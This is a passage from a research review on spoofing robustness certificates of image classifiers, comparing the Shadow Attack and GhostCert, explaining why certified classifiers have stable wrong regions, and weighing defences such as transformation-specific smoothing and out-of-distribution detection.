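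A region's score is the total saliency inside it, divided by the sum of its area and the photograph's total saliency. Suppose the photograph's total saliency is 5,000. A dog's head that covers 4,000 pixels, with an average saliency of 0.8, scores 3,200/9,000, or 0.36. A background of 30,000 pixels with an average saliency of 0.05 scores only 0.04, and a 300-pixel spot with the maximum saliency of 1 scores 0.06. Regions that are both important and reasonably large therefore score higher.

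Vo and colleagues expected changes that follow the outlines of real objects to look more natural. Confining a perturbation to fewer pixels doesn't make it fainter, though, because those pixels must change more to keep the same ℓ2 length.

GhostCert also uses a simpler loss than the Shadow Attack. If any wrong label will do, the attacker raises the average cross-entropy for the true label, so a single search replaces the separate searches for each wrong label. This loss doesn't reward agreement among the noisy copies on one wrong label, but the large spoofed radii mean that most of them did agree. The result is somewhat surprising because Cohen and colleagues had found a similar loss ineffective. GhostCert's budgets of 2 to 10 may have been large enough for it to work.

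### The same photographs under both attacks

Vo and colleagues displayed two photographs with the results of both attacks. The table compares each perturbation with the theoretical minimum.

| Photograph | Attack | Clean radius r | Spoofed radius R | Minimum, r + R | Actual length | Actual ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shadow Attack | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.28 | 8.6 |
| First | GhostCert | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 4 | 2.5 |
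| Second | Shadow Attack | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 12.94 | 7.1 |
| Second | GhostCert | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 6 | 3.3 |

In both cases, GhostCert got at least as large a certificate with a perturbation less than half as long. On the first photograph, its certificate was three times as large as the genuine one.

The difference between 1.14 and 1.23 means very little. Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noisy copies, so the largest radius they could certify at σ = 0.5 was 1.23. The pictures don't state the noise level, but three of the four spoofed radii are exactly 1.23, so σ was almost certainly 0.5 and those three votes were unanimous. At that noise level, a radius of 1.14 means that two of the 1,000 copies received a different label. A larger sample might have produced larger certified radii for both attacks.

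GhostCert's perturbations may also be closer to the minimum length than the last column suggests, because r + R usually underestimates that minimum for a smoothed classifier. If the wrong label had 0.1% of the vote on the first clean photograph, the sharper bound would put the minimum at about 2.8, and a perturbation of length 4 would be only 1.4 times that.

A perturbation shorter than 4 might also have worked. At each step, GhostCert rescales the perturbation to the full budget and then trims it to the chosen regions, so the attacker uses roughly the whole budget even if less would do. The two lengths in the table, 4 and 6, are two of the budgets that Vo and colleagues tried. A search for the shortest perturbation at a fixed spoofed radius would give a better comparison with the theoretical minimum, but neither group ran one.

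### Results on three defences

Two photographs show only that such cases exist. For the main experiments, Vo and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs for each combination of classifier and noise level, choosing only photographs that the classifier had labelled and certified correctly. They tried budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For comparison, they ran the original Shadow Attack and a version of it with the same hard limits on length.

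They attacked three defences:

- a single ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ordinary randomized smoothing;
- an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, which averages the networks' scores for each noisy copy before the vote;
- DensePure, which uses a diffusion model (a network that can remove noise from images) to clean each noisy copy before a large classifier labels it.

On the single network, GhostCert had a higher success rate than both versions of the Shadow Attack at every noise level. Its spoofed radii were close to or larger than those of the clean photographs.

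The ensemble made a bigger difference to the Shadow Attack than to GhostCert. With σ = 0.25 and any wrong label allowed, GhostCert succeeded on about 100% of photographs, while both versions of the Shadow Attack levelled off at around 40%, far below the near-perfect success rates of 2020. Part of the drop may come from how Vo and colleagues set up the Shadow Attack, since their list of settings omits its penalty weights and the number of wrong labels tried.

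Vo and colleagues report that DensePure resisted the attacks best. GhostCert's success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100%, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's spoofed radii were about the same as the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller, so its advantages here were its higher success rate and smaller perturbations.

These success rates may include attacks that did not spoof a certificate. The main text counts photographs that the defence misclassifies, but the formula in the appendix counts every photograph that is no longer certified with its original label, including any on which the defence abstains.

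The evidence for strong spoofed certificates is weakest at high noise levels. For the ensemble at σ = 1, every attack produced spoofed radii below those of the clean photographs. The spoofed averages also cover only successful attacks, while the clean averages probably cover all 100 photographs. If so, the two averages come from different sets of images wherever an attack often failed.

### Choosing the wrong label

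Ghiasi and colleagues accepted any wrong label, but some attackers need a particular one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the label in advance, and Vo and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier certified that label. To limit computation, they tried one target label per photograph, taken from the next image in the dataset with a different label.

GhostCert got the chosen label certified on more than 80% of photographs against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Both attacks succeeded less often with more noise.

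Much of that decline follows from Salman and colleagues' limit, under which a label's probability, converted to standard deviations, can rise by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. At σ = 1, a budget of 2 can raise it by only 2 standard deviations, so a label needs at least 2.3% of the vote on the clean photograph to reach half. Few labels picked arbitrarily from a thousand classes would have that much. At σ = 0.25, the same budget allows a rise of 8 standard deviations, which is enough for almost any label.

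A targeted attack that fails can still stop the classifier from answering. Vo and colleagues called this denial of service and reported how often the single network abstained under GhostCert:

| ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

The original Shadow Attack, with no limit on length, caused abstentions on 25%, 27% and 34% of photographs at the three noise levels.

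A larger budget can raise the abstention rate by moving photographs out of the region with the right label and into the uncertain area near a boundary, or lower it by moving photographs through that area to a certificate for the target. At σ = 1 the rate keeps rising as the budget grows, so a budget of 10 probably still left many photographs near a boundary. The 84% rate at σ = 0.5 is hard to explain, since the rate was only 8% at the noise levels on either side.

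### Do the salient regions make the attack shorter?

Vo and colleagues varied which regions of the picture the attacker could change, using 20 photographs and the ensemble at σ = 0.5. The table gives the success rates.

| Pixels the attacker could change | Any wrong label, budget 2 | Any wrong label, budget 10 | Chosen label, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most salient regions | 35% | 90% | 30% |
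| Five random regions | 10% | 45% | 0% |
| A random half of all pixels | 33% | 90% | 5% |

With a budget of 2, no version got the chosen label certified. When any wrong label counted as success, the salient regions worked no better than a random half of the pixels. They seemed to help with a chosen label, at 30% against 5%, but in a sample of 20 that is a difference of only five photographs.

So the regions probably aren't the main reason that GhostCert needs shorter perturbations than the Shadow Attack. A hard limit alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the Shadow Attack did worse even when Vo and colleagues gave it the same limits. The Shadow Attack's penalties are therefore a likely cause, since they rule out many short perturbations that would fool the classifier but look rough. The choice of regions may still affect appearance, which this test didn't measure.

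### Which attack looks more natural?

Vo and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test which attack's images look more natural. For each budget, participants saw ten pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural image in each pair. One of the ten pairs was a check with an obvious alteration, and Vo and colleagues discarded the answers of participants who failed it or finished in under a minute. Nearly 50 participants remained for budgets 2 and 10.

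| GhostCert's ℓ2 budget | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing GhostCert | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

If the two attacks looked equally natural, the share would be about 50%. GhostCert did better at every budget, and its lead was largest at the two smallest budgets, as expected. But each percentage comes from only about nine pairs, and both attacks had to succeed for a pair to qualify. It is also unclear whether the Shadow Attack images came from the version with a hard limit. If they came from the original, participants may have been comparing a GhostCert perturbation of length 2 with one several times as long.

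The study compared two attacks and included no clean photographs, so it didn't test whether people would notice either attack. A participant could find both images in a pair obviously altered and still prefer the one from GhostCert.

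## Why do certified classifiers have stable wrong regions near ordinary images?

An attacker can spoof a certificate only if the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout a region containing an image that people would take for the original. The geometric part of the explanation for such regions is simple arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the label is wrong. The other explanations concern how smoothing and training affect the labels a network assigns, and the evidence for them is indirect.

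### Why the noise doesn't wash the change away

At σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing adds separate random noise to each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph. The noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194. A Shadow Attack perturbation of length 13 is less than a tenth as long. Cohen and colleagues suggested that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones, so one might expect this noise to drown out the attack.

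The Gaussian noise doesn't cancel the perturbation, because almost all of the noise's length lies in directions unrelated to it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, including the perturbation's. The attack moves the image by 13 in that direction, which is 26 standard deviations, so the noise almost never pushes the image back that far.

If the perturbation brightens the whole photograph evenly, each value rises by about 0.034. That is too small to detect in any single value, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. But when a network averages over the whole picture, the noise nearly cancels, and the rise is 26 times the remaining standard deviation of 0.0013.

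Noise hides short perturbations but not long ones. An observer who knows the clean image and the perturbation could try to guess from one noisy copy whether the perturbation is present. If the perturbation has length 0.3, the best possible guess is right about 62% of the time. At length 4, which was enough for one of the GhostCert examples, the best guess is wrong about once in 30,000 tries, and at length 13 less than once in 10³⁸.

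This argument doesn't depend on the pattern, so speckle of length 13 would be as detectable in the noisy copies as shading of the same length. The argument also doesn't show that a classifier will mislabel those copies, since a perfect classifier could detect the shading and still answer "panda".

### How close the other labels are

Photographs of different things can be close together in ℓ2 distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a distance of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed another image by 22. A classifier that labels both versions of the goldfinch picture correctly must therefore change its label within a distance of 19. The Shadow Attack's perturbation has a length of 13,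 about two-thirds of that distance, so it is large by comparison even though the resulting image still looks like the original.

A network's wrong regions can come much closer than that. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for images that resemble one thing but keep the label of another. In one example, they started with a photograph of a goose and moved it towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier:

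1. Find the direction from the current image to the terrier.
2. Remove the part of that direction that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and take a step along the rest.
3. Add a small correction that raises the confidence again.
4. Repeat, and stop if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

To a close approximation, small steps change the confidence along only one of the 150,528 available directions, so step 2 usually still allows most of the movement. The final picture looked like a terrier, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled it "goose" with very high confidence.

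They repeated this with about 1,000 source photographs and five targets for each. The average difference between the final image and its target comes to an ℓ2 length of about 3 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 11 for an adversarially trained one, on a 224-by-224 photograph. GhostCert and Shadow Attack perturbations have similar lengths.

This is strong evidence that wrong regions reach ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that they are wide enough there for a spoofed certificate, which needs the region to extend some distance from the image in every direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested networks without smoothing. They also found that confidence collapsed when they continued even slightly past the final image on the line from the source image. The final image is therefore at the tip of a region, where a certificate would have a tiny radius or none.

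### How smoothing reshapes the regions

Smoothing itself can make some wrong regions larger. Suppose a base classifier assigns "cat" to a small pocket of images surrounded by "dog". Near the edge of the pocket, many noisy copies of an image land outside it, so the majority vote is "dog". With enough noise, the vote is "dog" everywhere and the pocket disappears. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that bounded regions shrink this way as the noise grows. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes how large, unbounded regions expand as the bounded ones shrink.

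Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by computing accuracy separately for each class. At σ = 0.12, accuracy ranged from about 68% for the worst class to 93% for the best. At σ = 1, it ranged from 21% to 73%.

The imbalance was far worse for networks that had not trained on noise. At σ = 0.5, more than three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy, while the best class had 98%. The smoothed classifier was presumably giving that label to almost every image, much like a constant classifier, which certifies every image.

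An attacker could exploit this by aiming for a label whose region has grown. The theorem and the accuracy figures are solid, but the link to spoofing is a guess. Ghiasi and colleagues did not report which wrong labels their attack produced. If it produced favoured classes such as "ship" far more often than "cat", that would support this explanation.

### Training on noise and smooth changes

The explanation that best fits the Shadow Attack's appearance involves spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern varies across an image. Any change to an image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Fog and broad shadows are mostly low-frequency, while speckle has much more high-frequency content.

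Natural photographs have most of their power in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise therefore obscures fine detail but leaves broad patterns fairly clear. The base classifiers for randomized smoothing usually train on noisy images, so they learn to rely on these broad patterns, which a smooth perturbation alters.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained on Gaussian noise. They used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and tested both on standard sets of artificially corrupted pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures labelled correctly. (Shot noise is the grain that appears in photographs taken in dim light.)

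| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 70% | 67% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 44% | 36% |

Training on noise greatly improved accuracy on grainy images but lowered it on images with fog or altered contrast. It barely affected accuracy under brightness changes, which are also smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the loss.

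Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to each picture, with a fixed ℓ2 length of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. Noise training made the networks much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. In another test, they added random low-frequency noise of length 8 to CIFAR-10 pictures. When the noise came from the narrowest band they singled out, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

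PGD attacks on the adversarially trained network produced perturbations concentrated in the low frequencies, although PGD has no smoothness penalty. The Shadow Attack's smoothness penalty may restrict the attacker little against such a network, because the most effective perturbations are already fairly smooth.

One of their experiments went against the simple version of this explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, then tested it on foggy pictures. At the highest fog severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, even though the noise-trained network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They guessed that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which carry so much of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with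 frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

### The same test on smoothed classifiers

The networks in those tests had no smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. They sorted 15 kinds of corruption into three groups by frequency and measured the average certified radius for each group, counting a wrong label as a radius of 0.

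| Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG compression) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Mid-frequency (mostly blurs) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency (brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.155 |

On CIFAR-10, the average fell by 6% for high-frequency corruptions and by 35% for low-frequency ones. On ImageNet, it fell by 36% and 74%, respectively. Sun, Mehra and colleagues pointed out that empirically robust networks stayed accurate on all three groups, which suggests that low-frequency corruptions are not harder for every network.

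In the same test with single waves of length 4 on CIFAR-10, the average radius was always below 0.3 for mid-to-low-frequency waves, whether the base classifier was trained on plain noise or with SmoothAdv or MACER.

These results show that smooth changes damage correct certificates, but a spoof also requires a certificate for a wrong label. An average radius that counts every wrong label as 0 can't distinguish a foggy truck that the classifier labels a ship with a large certified radius from one on which it abstains. The same data could show whether smooth changes also produce certificates for wrong labels if the radii of those labels were reported separately.

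The weakness seems to depend partly on training. Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random changes at all frequencies, and added a penalty for inconsistent answers to different versions of a picture. This raised the low-frequency average from 0.301 to 0.384 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.155 to 0.239 on ImageNet. The clean averages also rose, to 0.535 and 0.750, so most of the gap between clean and low-frequency pictures remained. They did not test whether these networks were harder to spoof.

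### When a classifier is too stable

Certified training rewards a network for keeping its label when the picture changes, so the network may keep its label even when the change alters the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) called such cases invariance-based adversarial examples.

In spoofing, for example, the picture still shows a panda but the classifier's label changes to "gibbon". The reverse happens in an invariance-based example inside a certified ball, where a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 while the label stays "3". In both cases, the certificate is valid and the altered image has the wrong label.

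Tramèr and colleagues used human labellers to check whether the true label had changed. They built the examples from MNIST digits with a program that looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An example counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

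| Allowed change | Made by | Examples with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount, to a few pixels (26 on average for successes) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 for every pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 for every pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 for every pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 for every pixel | Hand | 88% |

All the human labelers gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

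A limit of 0.4 is easily large enough to blur out one digit and sketch in another, since on a scale from 0 to 1 a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can rise to 0.4. But Zhang and colleagues, who made the CROWN-IBP networks, had released a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit. On the 100 program-made examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 handmade ones.

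Tramèr and colleagues also found that this problem grew with the size of the changes a network was trained to resist. It extended beyond the training limit, as a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on examples that used changes of 0.3 or more. That wider effect is more relevant to spoofing than the certified digit classifier is. The CROWN-IBP networks that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked have certificates for changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which will rarely turn one object into another. Excessive stability would have to extend well beyond the certified distance to explain the spoofed certificates on those networks.

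### How too much stability could produce a spoof

Jacobsen and colleagues studied a toy problem that shows how this could happen. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier calculates each point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random points, because the other 10 coordinates contribute very little to their distance.

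An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until most of its length lies in the coordinates the classifier ignores. The point's true label is still "outer", but the classifier computes a much shorter length and labels it "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues used this example to show that ignoring a few coordinates causes both kinds of mistake, since an attacker can also move an inner point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's prediction.

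The same setup allows a spoofed certificate to be much stronger than a typical correct one. Suppose the classifier's threshold is about 1.14, halfway between the distances it usually measures for the two spheres. A typical inner point is then about 0.15 from the threshold, so a perfect certifier would give it a radius of 0.15. An outer point with all its length in the hidden coordinates appears to be at the centre, so the certifier would label it "inner" with a radius of 1.14, more than seven times as large. To create such a point, the attacker has to move a typical outer point by about 1.7.

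Some evidence suggests that training for stability has a similar effect on real networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew triangles between a source photograph and pairs of blind spots, and measured the network's average confidence in the source label across each triangle. It was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, even though the adversarially trained network was less confident about the source photographs themselves. Adversarial training had pushed the blind spots further from the target photographs but made the area between the blind spots more uniform. If this carried over to smoothed classifiers, an attacker would need larger perturbations but could get stronger certificates.

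The pattern didn't hold for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Adversarial training lowered its average confidence across the triangles from 0.68 to 0.59, partly because the adversarially trained model was less confident overall. A triangle is also only a two-dimensional slice of the space, so high confidence across it doesn't guarantee that the region is wide in every direction.

The human-labelling results show that classifiers can be excessively stable on digits at large perturbation limits. It is reasonable to suspect the same for photographs at the much smaller distances used in practice, and evidence from unsmoothed networks gives this some support.

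### Telling the causes apart

No known study has isolated these causes for the Shadow Attack, but a few results limit what each one can explain. GhostCert gets large certificates for wrong labels without a smoothness penalty, so an attacker doesn't have to optimize for smoothness. Its perturbations might still be fairly smooth, as PGD's were against the adversarially trained network. The CROWN-IBP networks were trained with interval bounds instead of Gaussian noise and had no smoothing at test time, so neither noise training nor the shrinking of regions can explain the spoofed certificates on those networks. Some of the certified wrong labels there may have needed no attack, however.

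A direct test would vary the classifier and the attack separately. Researchers could train the same network with plain noise, with noise plus changes at all frequencies, and with SmoothAdv, then attack each version with low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations of the same ℓ2 length. If the frequency explanation is right, low-frequency attacks should produce much larger certificates, and training on changes at all frequencies should shrink that advantage. If excessive stability is the main cause, SmoothAdv should make wrong labels more stable at every frequency. The ablation studies by Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. varied only the attack.

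## How should certificates be used, and what could cover the gap?

Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both accept that spoofed certificates are mathematically valid, and both warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. The debate is over how useful a certificate is in a deployed system, where nobody knows the true label or how far an attacker may have moved the image.

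### Training, evaluation and inference

Mangal and colleagues defend certification against small norm-bounded changes, and they separate three uses for it:

- In training, the developer rewards the network for being easy to certify, as CROWN-IBP does.
- In evaluation, the researcher counts how many labelled test images get both the right label and a certificate.
- At inference, the deployed system tries to certify each new input, and may reject the input or refer it to a person if it can't.

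Spoofing undermines certificates only when they are used at inference. Training and evaluation start from clean images with known labels, so an attacker who gets a certificate for an altered panda image doesn't change the results.

Mangal and colleagues think certification is most useful when it is part of training. Certifying even a small network can take five minutes per input if the network was not trained for it. They also consider randomized smoothing too computationally demanding at inference, and prefer networks with a known limit on how quickly their scores can change, because certifying these takes almost no extra computation. Most published spoofing results therefore concern a defence that they would not use at inference. Their preferred networks have the same weakness in principle, though, since those certificates also cover only the region around the received input.

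For them, robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. If an invisible change can flip a classifier's label, the classifier is unfit for security-critical work, however well it does otherwise. They also doubt that anyone can certify robustness to every change that leaves an image looking the same, because "looks the same" has no formal definition. A second network could judge the similarity of two images, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. (A deployed system also has no clean image to give the judge.)

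### "Security theater"

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They accept that incomplete protection is better than none, but think the word "guarantee" will lead organisations with certified classifiers to neglect other safeguards.

This prediction about how organisations behave rests mainly on an analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising. It is plausible, but Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted certified defences, so there may have been few people to mislead.

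Cullen and colleagues also argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. If the system can't prove that a label is stable, the operator can send the image to a person. This need not create much work, since a smoothed classifier seldom abstains on ordinary photographs when it votes over enough noisy copies. But a missing certificate doesn't prove that anyone attacked the image, and an attacker can cause abstentions on purpose to overwhelm the reviewers. Mangal and colleagues make a similar point about failed checks.

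So the two groups roughly agree about inputs that fail certification, and differ over how much an operator should trust inputs that pass. Cullen and colleagues allow that an operator could use the radius to rank inputs by risk, but an attacker who can spoof a large radius will have their input ranked as low risk.

### The attack is outside the threat model

Defenders of certification can reply that spoofing doesn't violate the guarantee, because the certificate covers changes up to a stated size and the attacker made a larger one. An attack like this doesn't break the defence under the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out.

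The reply is correct, but it means accepting that a certificate at inference protects the label only if the attacker's change was small enough, and the classifier cannot check this. It also means accepting that the norm is a poor measure of what people notice. According to Mangal and colleagues, the norm limit was originally meant to keep changes imperceptible. A Shadow Attack perturbation exceeds the limit and can still be hard to see.

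Real attackers may not care about being subtle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who post explicit images and try to evade automatic filters. They used conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture, which no certificate for small changes would cover.

### Enforcing a limit on the attacker

The most direct remedy is to enforce the certificate's assumption that the attacker moves the image by less than the certified radius. The certificate then rules out a change of label, whether the perturbation is smooth or speckled. An ℓ2 limit of 1 would exclude all the Shadow Attack and GhostCert perturbations whose lengths Vo and colleagues displayed.

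The classifier can't enforce this limit. Someone who uploads a file to a website controls every pixel, and the website can't measure how far the file is from an original it never had. If it had the original, it could classify that instead.

A limit is realistic when the operator controls most of how the image is produced and the attacker can interfere only weakly. Suppose a factory camera sends pictures over a secure link, and the attacker can only cause electrical interference in the sensor. An engineer could measure the strongest possible interference and compare it with the certified radius. But if the attacker could also shine a lamp on the scene, the shadow might have an ℓ2 length far above the limit, even if the camera and link worked perfectly.

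The limit and the certificate must also use the same norm. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms, but the converted radius can be much smaller. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. If the engineer found that interference could change every colour value by one level, that certificate wouldn't be enough.

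### Certificates for brightness, contrast and rotation

Another approach is to certify the kinds of change that people regard as harmless. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this for brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and several other changes, using "transformation-specific smoothing". Ordinary randomized smoothing adds separate noise to each pixel, whereas TSS randomizes the setting of a transformation. For brightness, it adds the same random number to every pixel in a copy of the image, with a new number for each copy, so each copy is evenly brighter or darker than the original.

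The vote and the radius formula work as before, except that τ, the standard deviation of the random number, replaces σ. The radius now measures an even change in brightness. If τ is 0.25 and the winning label provably gets 95% of the vote, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.4 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 155, hundreds of times the radius of a typical ordinary certificate.

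The method works because two brightness changes in a row amount to one larger change. Rotation is harder because a computer has to blend neighbouring pixels when it turns an image, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give quite the same picture as one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles (556 for CIFAR-10) and compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each. They then prove that the picture at any angle in between lies inside one of the certified balls.

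They tested 500 images from each dataset. The table gives the share that got the right label and a certificate for the whole range of changes. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network under the strongest attacks they tried. That network correctly labeled 74.4% of clean images.

| Range of changes | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, ordinary network under attack |
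|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, plus any ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% | 14.0% |

Certification worked very well for brightness and contrast, where it reduced accuracy only slightly while the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed. It was much less successful for rotation on ImageNet, where the certified share was lower than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

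### Why a brightness certificate doesn't cover a shadow

A brightness certificate covers changes described by a single number, but the one-channel Shadow Attack chooses a separate number for every pixel. Suppose an attacker brightens the left half of a 224-by-224 photograph by 10 levels and leaves the right half alone. This equals brightening the whole photograph by 5 levels, then raising the left half by another 5 and lowering the right half by 5. The certificate covers the uniform change but not the remainder, which has an ℓ2 length of about 7.6. TSS can also cover a leftover ℓ2 change, as in the last row of the table, but only up to 0.05, about 1/150 of that size.

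If the attacker brightens one half of the image and darkens the other by the same amount, the uniform part of the change is zero, so the brightness certificate doesn't help. Adding contrast doesn't help much either, because it adds only one more parameter for the whole image.

It may be possible to certify a richer family of shadows. Suppose the attacker can add any mixture of 64 smooth patterns of light and dark, each with an ℓ2 length of 1 and all at right angles to one another. Adding two mixtures in a row is the same as adding a single combined mixture, so Li and colleagues' theorem for additive changes applies. Certifying every mixture up to a length of 13 with a 99% vote would require adding random amounts of each pattern, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. This noise would shift a typical colour value by roughly 29 levels in broad patches, which a well-trained network might tolerate.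 Ordinary smoothing with the same radius would need the same standard deviation in every colour value, which is over 1,400 levels and would leave nothing of the picture.

This calculation shows only that the noise need not destroy the image. An attacker who knew the 64 patterns could use a slightly rougher perturbation that lies partly outside the family. A certificate of this kind would also still be centred on the received image, so an attacker able to go beyond the certified range could look for an image that keeps its wrong label under all 64 patterns, just as the Shadow Attack does for Gaussian noise.

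Certification is also slow, which is another obstacle at inference. Li and colleagues usually needed 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. The training might still be useful without the certificates. Networks trained for a mixture of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts were more accurate than ordinary ones on pictures with fog, snow and other corruptions that they hadn't trained on.

### Detecting images that don't belong

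A defender could also try to reject inputs that don't look like legitimate data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and usually mean images that show none of the classifier's classes. Networks often assign a high probability, called confidence, to their top label for these images.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks to be provably unsure about such images. They used interval bound propagation on a huge collection of miscellaneous pictures to calculate an upper bound on the network's confidence when an attacker changed each pixel by up to ε, and trained the network to lower that bound. With ten classes, for instance, confidence is at most about 23% if no label's score can exceed any other's by more than 1. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which isn't a CIFAR-10 class, they proved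 that confidence stays below 22.7% for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel.

They summarized the results with AUC, the probability that a random legitimate image gets higher confidence than a random outside image. Guessing would score 50%. For the guaranteed AUC, they assumed that every outside image gets the highest confidence the bounds allow.

| Classifier for | Outside images | ε | Ordinary AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
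|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of 100 other classes | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

The guarantee is nearly perfect when the outside images look nothing like the legitimate ones, and almost worthless when they look similar. A successful Shadow Attack image is extremely similar, since it is a photograph of a panda with slightly different shading. It is effectively a legitimate image, and the classifier should be confident about it as long as the label is "panda".

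Training the network to be unsure about Shadow Attack images could easily make it unsure about clean ones. Something similar happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the outside images included some pictures of the ten legitimate classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case penalty to all the outside images, ordinary AUC dropped to 70.0%. The figure of 85.6% comes from a version that exempted the hardest fifth of the images from the penalty.

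A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), kept the guarantee around outside images with almost no loss of accuracy. It also dealt with overconfidence far from the training data, but attacked photographs aren't far from that data. Even the goldfinch and pineapple pictures were only 19 apart, so a detector that rejected everything 13 away from known photographs would probably reject most new photographs too.

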